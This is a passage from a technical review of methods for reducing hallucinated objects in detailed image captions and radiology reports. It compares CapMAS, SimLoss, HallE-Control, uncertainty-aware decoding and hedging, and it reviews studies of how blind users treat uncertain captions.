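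The missing objects are mostly ones the original model mentions late. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR dropped 3% to 7% of the real objects in the first third of its list and 36% to 51% of those in the last third. Making the trained models write more didn't bring these objects back, since about 95% of the extra mentions repeated objects already in the caption. Lee had more success adding objects that the original model had named with high confidence. This brought coverage to within one point of the original's, and the share of distinct objects that were hallucinated stayed below the original's, though fewer than half of the added objects were actually in the image.

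A captioner that stops early leaves out the football and the letters alike, if it would have mentioned them late. Most of the reduction in CHAIR could therefore come from either kind of error. (The rewards in *BalCapRL* and *ClaimDiff-RL* give credit for completeness, which should counteract some of this shrinkage.)

### Checking each claim and rewriting the caption

Another approach lets the captioner make its mistakes and removes them afterwards. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (a different Lee), introduced a pipeline called CapMAS that does this without any training. Earlier researchers had split texts into single claims in order to score them, and a system called VisualFactChecker had revised captions with the help of an object detector. CapMAS uses the claims to repair the caption:

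1. A language model splits the caption into claims. "A house has a red roof and a chimney" becomes one claim about the roof and one about the chimney.
2. A vision-language model gets the picture and one claim at a time, with the question "True or False?"
3. A formula turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score, and claims that score above a threshold count as false.
4. The language model rewrites the caption without the false claims.

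Checking claims one at a time matters because a model relies more on its own text as a caption gets longer. In a test on detailed captions by LLaVA-NeXT, Lee and colleagues asked the model about each object separately, without showing it the caption. Its answers separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 81.4%, compared with 57.5% for the probability the model had assigned to the word while writing. Giving a model its whole caption to revise can make the caption less accurate. After GPT-4V revised its own captions three times, the share of true claims fell from 77.1% to 69.8%.

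The score in step 3 is

$$h = -\log\big(\max(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}},\ \varepsilon)\big)$$

where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. The original paper prints "min" instead of "max", which must be a slip, since a clearly true claim would then get about the worst possible score and a clearly false one no score at all. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, print the working version. The probabilities below are invented, and ε is one millionth.

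| Claim | True | False | Difference | Score *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a chest of drawers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| There are letters in the drawer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.8 |
| There is a football on top | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 13.8 |

The letters and the football both get the maximum value, because the formula replaces zero and every negative difference with ε. The filter therefore deletes both unsettled and contradicted claims. At the loosest threshold in the paper, 1.0, it keeps a claim only if the difference is at least 0.37, or a probability of about 68% for "True". At the strictest, 0.3, the probability must be at least 87%. The filter could therefore delete a sound inference, such as the light inside the carved pumpkin, if the checker gives it a probability of only 65%.

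The two errors can still be told apart one step earlier, in the difference column. A pipeline that kept the raw difference could delete the football and apply another rule to the letters. That would work only if the checker splits its probability evenly when the image doesn't show whether a claim is true, and the test with black images showed that small models often don't. When Jain and colleagues ran CapMAS, its final captions still called a mountain view "likely a popular hiking or nature-watching spot" and said that a box was probably for storage. So in practice the filter lets some unverifiable claims through because they sound right.

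Lee and colleagues measured factuality, the percentage of a caption's claims that GPT-4o judged true, and coverage, the percentage of detailed questions about the picture that a language model could answer from the caption alone. Each model checked its own captions. Each table cell gives factuality, then coverage.

| Model | No checking | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
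| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 59.9, 47.9 | 72.2, 46.9 | 76.9, 43.7 | 76.8, 40.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 62.1, 48.5 | 77.9, 45.8 | 79.9, 42.1 | 80.5, 39.6 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 65.5, 48.2 | 75.9, 47.3 | 78.8, 46.0 | 81.7, 42.5 |

The loosest threshold gave the best trade-off, raising factuality by 10 to 16 points while lowering coverage by one to three points. Stricter thresholds lost much more coverage for each point of factuality gained. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CapMAS raised factuality from 52.8% to 63.4% and lowered coverage from 34.3% to 33.1%. On the same captions, VCD lowered factuality to 44.6% and raised coverage to 39.3%.

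A weak checker also deletes things that a strong captioner described correctly. With LLaVA-NeXT-13B as the checker, GPT-4V's factuality rose from 77.1% to 85.3%, but its coverage fell from 53.5% to 48.4%. With InternVL-Chat-V1.5, factuality reached 82.1% and coverage stayed the same.

GPT-4o had to call every claim true or false, so we can't tell from the gains whether CapMAS removed more objects that the image contradicts or more that it can't confirm. GPT-4o also accepted only 62.8% of the claims in a set of careful human captions, so it is harsh or mistaken fairly often, and the comparisons between methods are more informative than the percentages themselves.

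### The same accuracy in one pass

Jain and colleagues timed CapMAS at 115 seconds per picture and their own method, SimLoss, at under six. SimLoss does its work during training. A separate, fixed model turns each picture into a list of numbers that captures its details. The captioner learns to make its internal summary of a picture match that picture's list better than the lists of other pictures in the same batch. This training needs no captions, and the extra model isn't used when the captioner writes.

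| Method | Factuality | Coverage | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untreated | 78.8% | 60.0% | 348 |
| CapMAS | 84.7% | 60.0% | 190 |
| SimLoss | 84.9% | 59.9% | 115 |

SimLoss matched CapMAS without losing coverage, which makes it the strongest of these remedies on detailed captions. Part of the gain may again come from captions stopping early. Several of the captions that Jain and colleagues print break off mid-sentence, so a length limit may have cut off the later part, where hallucination is more likely.

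In the eight example pictures, SimLoss seems to have removed more unverifiable content than contradicted content, the opposite of what a remedy for misreading the picture should do. The untreated model's caption placed a wooden sign in "possibly a campsite, a cabin", and CapMAS's caption attributed "unity" and "balance" to a stone carving. SimLoss's captions left out both remarks but still included some guesses, for instance that a sculpture was in a museum or gallery. SimLoss also described that sculpture, a driftwood moose, as a deer, a mistake that the more cautious captioners avoided. Eight pictures are too few to settle whether this pattern holds more generally.

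## Handling objects that the image cannot confirm

A sharper photograph of the chest would show more of the wood grain, but not what is in the drawers. Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability, makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{letters}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{no letters}\mid\text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{letters})}{P(\text{no letters})}\times\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{letters})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{no letters})}$$

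The photograph would look the same with or without letters in the drawer, so the last fraction is 1. If one drawer in ten holds letters, the probability that this one does is 10% both before and after looking at the picture, at any resolution. By contrast, if a football on top of the chest would escape notice in only one photograph in a thousand, seeing none lowers a starting probability of 10% to about 0.01%. A better vision encoder helps a captioner get from 10% to 0.01% for the football, but it can't change the probability for the letters.

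A captioner can then leave the letters out, say they may be there, mark them as an inference, or check another source, such as a second photograph or the owner of the chest.

This argument is nearly true by definition. If a better model noticed the corner of an envelope sticking out of the drawer, then the picture already contained evidence of letters. So we can't use the argument to estimate how many of the objects that people would call unverifiable are actually unverifiable.

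### Methods that remove both errors

Some methods reduce both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination without distinguishing between them. A pipeline such as CapMAS deletes any claim that its checker flags as doubtful, and a captioner that stops early names fewer objects of every kind. Both apply the first of the four choices, leaving content out, to the whole caption. They show that the two errors do not always need different methods.

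But omission has different costs for the two. Deleting the football costs the reader nothing, while deleting a sink just outside the frame may remove something true and useful. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1 to the reader and a wrong one costs *c*. Naming an object with probability *p* is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 4, the caption should mention an object only if it is more than 80% likely to be present, so it would include a sink at 95% but not letters at 10%. If the caption is about medicine and *c* is 99, even the sink's 95% would be too low.

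*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) suggests how much correct content strict omission can remove. It tests a filter that scores claims that an object exists by how much the model's confidence depends on the image, and keeps only those above a threshold. To limit the hallucination rate to 5%, the filter could keep only 18% of 1,440 claims. If half the claims were true, as the paper's description of them as "balanced" suggests, it kept only about a third of the true ones. Allowing a rate of 20% raised the share kept to 40%. Acquiring more evidence from the image improved the score's AUROC from 83.8% to 87.9%, but this cannot confirm what is inside a closed drawer.

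### HallE-Control

Zhai and colleagues tried to control and mark guesses instead of deleting them all. Their method, HallE-Control, adds one small trainable layer to LLaVA:

1. A recognition program called RAM looks for MSCOCO's labelled objects in each photograph. This sorts the labels into detected and undetected objects.
2. GPT-4 writes about 10,000 detailed captions from the detected objects only.
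3. A second set has about 23,000 of LLaVA's original training captions, which mention both groups. Square brackets go around the undetected objects, as in "[person]".
4. The new layer trains on the first set with a control value of −1 and on the second with +1. The rest of the model stays fixed.
5. Whoever uses the captioner can then choose any value from −1 (fewest guesses) to +1 (most).

Just before LLaVA scores the possible next words, it has summarised the image and the text so far in a list of numbers, *e*. If *H* is the final step that turns this list into scores, *W* the new layer and ε the control value, then

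$$\text{scores} = H(e + \varepsilon W e)$$

At ε = 0 the original model is unchanged. The table gives results on CCEval, their test with 100 detailed captions.

| Model | Control value | Object mentions that are hallucinated | Coverage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | none | 25.3% | 33.6% | 110 |
| | +1 | 26.6% | 32.8% | 109 |
| | −0.5 | 24.9% | 35.9% | 118 |
| | −1 | 20.9% | 33.9% | 134 |
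| LLaVA-13B | none | 16.0% | 33.4% | 109 |
| | +1 | 14.6% | 36.1% | 102 |
| | −0.5 | 13.8% | 33.1% | 106 |
| | −1 | 6.4% | 34.4% | 136 |

Coverage held up at −1, better than it did under most of the remedies for contradicted objects. For the larger model, though, almost all of the improvement comes between −0.5 and −1, so the control allows little gradual adjustment. The larger model was also trained on captions that kept their brackets, so the scoring rule for bracketed objects may account for part of its gain. The smaller model's captions had no brackets, and its hallucination rate fell by only about 17%.

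The paper's headline 44% reduction in hallucination comes from a different model, a LLaVA-7B that Zhai and colleagues trained directly on the bracketed captions, without a control layer. Its coverage rose from 33.6% to 37.6%. Its hallucination rate fell to 14.0%, but only under the same scoring rule, which never counts bracketed objects as errors. In fact, 64% of the bracketed objects were hallucinated, and counting them brings the rate back to about 25%, its original level. The same calculation for the 13B version gives about 19%, somewhat worse than the original 16%.

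The bracketing model named wrong objects about as often as before, but it put brackets around more than 40% of them. The brackets are still useful because a reader who knows what they mean can treat a bracketed object as more likely wrong than right, and an unbracketed one as 83% likely to be right.

In the training data, the brackets mark objects that are on MSCOCO's list of things in the picture but that RAM didn't detect, such as the people behind the train window. A careful viewer might still see these objects, so the brackets don't specifically mark what the image cannot confirm. Nobody would have labelled letters in a closed drawer, so the model never saw such an object in brackets. It may have learned to bracket guesses in general, and the high error rate inside the brackets fits that, but we can't tell from CCEval's object lists how many of those guesses the image could neither confirm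 nor rule out.

One of the paper's examples shows why including an object as a marked guess can be better than leaving it out. A cat behind a door reaches a paw under it, and the rest of the cat is hidden. A robot that knows about the cat should not push the door. The paw is visible evidence of the cat, so this guess would also pass the *BalCapRL* evaluation rule. The example caption adds that the cat is standing and curious, which the robot does not need to know.

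### Uncertainty that more training can reduce

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, discourage guesses while the model is writing. Their method modifies beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial captions, extends each by every possible next token, and again keeps the best. Uncertainty-aware beam search ranks a partial caption *y* for image *x* by

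$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

where *u* is the model's total uncertainty over the caption so far and λ sets the size of the penalty. Take two invented candidates. The caption ending in "mirror" has a log probability of −4.0 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and the one ending in "box" has −4.2 and 0.01. Ordinary beam search prefers the mirror. With λ = 20 the scores become −5.0 and −4.4, and the box wins.

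Xiao and Wang split *u* into two parts by using five models in place of one. Entropy, written *H* here, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With *M* models, predictions *p*₁ to *p*ₘ and average prediction *p̄*, the parts are

$$u_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) \qquad\qquad u_{\text{epistemic}} = H(\bar p) - u_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

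Epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between the models, and better training can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when each model is unsure by itself, because the data leave the matter open. Two models and two possible words are enough to see the difference:

| Next word | Model 1 | Model 2 | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the closed drawer: letters or socks | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
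| On top of the chest: mirror or box | 95%, 5% | 5%, 95% | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The epistemic part corresponds only loosely to contradicted objects, and the aleatoric part only loosely to unverifiable ones. A model that splits its probability between "sofa" and "couch" has aleatoric uncertainty about an object in plain view. And if all the models learned from the same captions that drawers contain letters, each might give "letters" a probability of 95%. Both parts would then be small, and the penalty would miss the guess. Xiao and Wang point out that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

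Here are some of their results for a captioner called BUTD on MSCOCO. Generic captions are ones that would fit almost any picture.

| Penalty on | λ | Objects named | Hallucinated | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| epistemic | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| epistemic | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| aleatoric | 1 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| aleatoric | 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

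The strongest epistemic penalty removed roughly 170 hallucinated objects and 670 real ones, or about four real objects for each hallucinated one. A strong aleatoric penalty did much worse, making more than a quarter of the captions generic, including "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Describing any picture involves a lot of harmless uncertainty, so penalising the uncertainty that the picture leaves open doesn't single out the letters. The scores come from CHAIR, so we can't tell from them which of the two errors fell more.

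The method also needs several trained models. *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2023) notes that the method doesn't work with decoding that draws words at random.

### Earlier scans that the model never saw

Chest X-ray reports offer the clearest case of an unverifiable claim with a remedy of its own. Radiologists routinely compare a scan with the patient's previous one, writing that the heart is "unchanged" or that fluid has "decreased". A model that learns from such reports picks up the habit, then writes "unchanged" about a single image with nothing to compare it to. However well it reads the scan, the scan can't confirm the comparison. (These are claims about change and not objects, but the image leaves them open in the same way.)

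Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, removed comparisons with earlier exams from the training text. About 76% of their 226,759 reports contained at least one of 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" or "stable". They edited 103 reports by hand to develop two automatic editors. In one, a classifier flagged suspect sentences and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the other, called GILBERT, a small medical language model labelled each word "keep" or "remove". GILBERT was cheaper and agreed better with the human edits (F1 of 0.84 against 0.56), so they used it on the whole collection.

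The number of keyword uses in the training reports fell from 259,376 to 82,074, a drop of 68%. This figure does not cover what a model wrote afterwards. Some of the remaining uses are harmless. For example, "degenerative changes in the spine" does not refer to an earlier scan.

Ramesh and colleagues then retrained a report generator that retrieves suitable reports or sentences from the collection for each new scan. On 2,192 test images, with reports edited by a radiologist and two medical students, its best similarity score rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351. This is a relative improvement of 2.57%, though they call it absolute in the abstract. They also say the new reports contain far fewer invented comparisons. They give no count, but the claim is very likely true, since the system can only reuse sentences from the edited collection.

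Their examples also show the limits of deletion. "Heart size is stable" contains information about the heart, so the human editors had to replace it with a description of the heart's current state. GILBERT can only delete, and it left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." Removing one kind of unsupported statement from the text also did not make the retrained system read the scan correctly. In one example it avoided comparisons but reported a feeding tube that the reference report doesn't mention. The same sentence described the lower end of the tube as "not included on the image", which is a good model for captions because it states what the picture leaves out.

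*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) edits reports more carefully. GPT-4 labels each line by whether none, part or all of it depends on an earlier exam. It keeps lines that don't depend on one, rewrites those that partly do, and removes those that entirely do. It is instructed to prefer rewriting to removal, to save as much information as possible. The paper then uses preference training to discourage the report generator from inventing earlier exams.

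A hospital often has the earlier scan on file. Giving it to the model would let the model check an otherwise unverifiable comparison, which editing cannot do.

### Hedging and declining to answer

Most recent work on expressing doubt about images deals with question answering, where a model can decline to answer. A captioner can't decline in quite the same way, but it must still choose whether to mention each object or leave it out.

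The simplest approach is to tell the model to abstain when the image does not settle the question. *Dr. No* (2026) tested a prompt that told models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. This helped on unanswerable questions but also made the models refuse more of the answerable ones. The paper's own method instead adjusts internal features connected with abstaining, which is meant to make the models abstain more selectively.

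*HumblePRM* (2026) trains for the distinction more directly. It uses ambiguous pictures, such as poor photographs or images of partly hidden objects, and scores each step of the model's reasoning. These scores separate misreading the picture from reading it correctly but claiming too much, whereas a reward based only on the final answer does not distinguish the two. The trained models abstained considerably more on ambiguous images, while their accuracy on clear ones was roughly the same as with outcome-based training. Among these methods, this is the best sign that a model can learn restraint without becoming overcautious in general, though it is easier to recognise that a question about an ambiguous picture is doubtful than to recognise one doubtful word in a long caption.

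Hedges are harder to train because researchers disagree about how to count them. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) groups "possibly a bird" with "waiting for the train" as mentions that don't assert an object's presence. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests questions about physics in videos, counts a hedged answer that still picks a side as an answer, not an abstention. Both rules suit their purposes, but under the first a captioner could avoid every error by writing "possibly" before each noun, and under the second it gains nothing by admitting doubt. The penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* guards against the overuse of hedges but also falls on honest ones.

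A hedge is useful only if its strength matches the evidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most text models hedge badly by default but improve with explicit prompting or further training. People also differ considerably in how much doubt they infer from the same phrase, so even a well-chosen "probably" won't mean 80% to everyone.

### What blind readers do with a doubtful caption

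In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind people read 14 tweets with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The participants knew that captions could be wrong, and many captions opened with a disclaimer. One photograph showed Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage, with a tweet about proving wrong those who say that "our best days are behind us". The caption tentatively described it as a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant reconciled the caption with the tweet by supposing that the skateboarder was old. She normally checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, but said she would probably have shared this one.

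So a hedge at the start of a caption may not be enough. MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users. Some captions emphasized the chance that they were right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others the chance that they were wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). The table gives average ratings.

| Rating | Stressing correctness | Stressing error |
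|---|---|---|
| Trust, caption doesn't fit the tweet (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness, caption doesn't fit (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Helpfulness, caption fits (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Stressing the chance of error made readers more sceptical only where they had reason to be. The effect was small, and it did not matter whether the caption used numbers or words. The confidence figures could also be badly wrong. For example, the system identified an alligator on a golf course as a horse with 98% confidence.

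These errors were mostly contradicted objects. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) come closer to comparing the two kinds in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. They asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images, and sorted the answers into incorrect claims, speculative claims that the image can't verify, and opinions. For each image, a participant got a single description, a list of nine (three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), or a combined version showing where the nine agreed and differed.

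| Claims that participants flagged | Single | List of nine | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |

Showing disagreement helped participants catch both incorrect and speculative claims, but with the combined version they caught nine times as many incorrect claims and only about two and a half times as many speculative ones. This would be expected if models misread pictures in different ways but tend to make the same guesses. If three models all assume there are letters in the drawer, for example, the reader sees no disagreement. But the study was small, its incorrect claims included numbers on charts as well as objects, and it doesn't report how many claims of each kind there were to find.

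Participants took words such as "perhaps" as a warning. One judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no such words, even though it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. If a captioner hedges only some of its guesses, readers may trust the unhedged ones more than if it hedged none.

People who use these tools every day seem to trust them moderately. In a diary study, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), blind and low-vision users rated their trust at 3.75 out of 5 on average and their satisfaction at 4.15. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) accepted short answers when little was at stake, but for medication labels or medical reports they wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm the answer, and they were already seeking this confirmation without being prompted by the caption.

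Blind and low-vision users often lack a reason to look further. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that when a tool made a minor error, people tended to blame their own camera work or lighting, because the tool gave no specific feedback. A caption could give that feedback. Someone holding a medicine bottle would know from "the label is turned away from the camera", but not from "this may be aspirin", to turn the bottle round and take another picture.

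### Which remedy for which case

The ratings of evidence in the table are judgements based on the studies above and in earlier sections.

| Situation | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible suggests the object (letters in a drawer) | Leave it out | Good that omission lowers error counts, but at the cost of real objects; no separate count for unverifiable ones |
| Something visible suggests it (a paw under a door) | Name it as an inference, with the clue | Weak: sensible examples, but no trial of the rule in training |
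| The captioner will guess anyway | Mark its guesses | Moderate: bracketed objects were wrong far more often than others, in one test of 100 images |
| The training text refers to things outside the image (earlier scans) | Edit the text, or supply the missing source | Moderate for editing: far fewer references in the training reports, but no count for generated ones |
| The picture is unclear and a mistake would be serious (medicine) | Say what can't be seen and ask for another picture or a person | Weak to moderate: small studies of what blind users want and do |
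| Several models are available | Show where they disagree | Moderate for incorrect claims, weaker for speculative ones: 15 participants |
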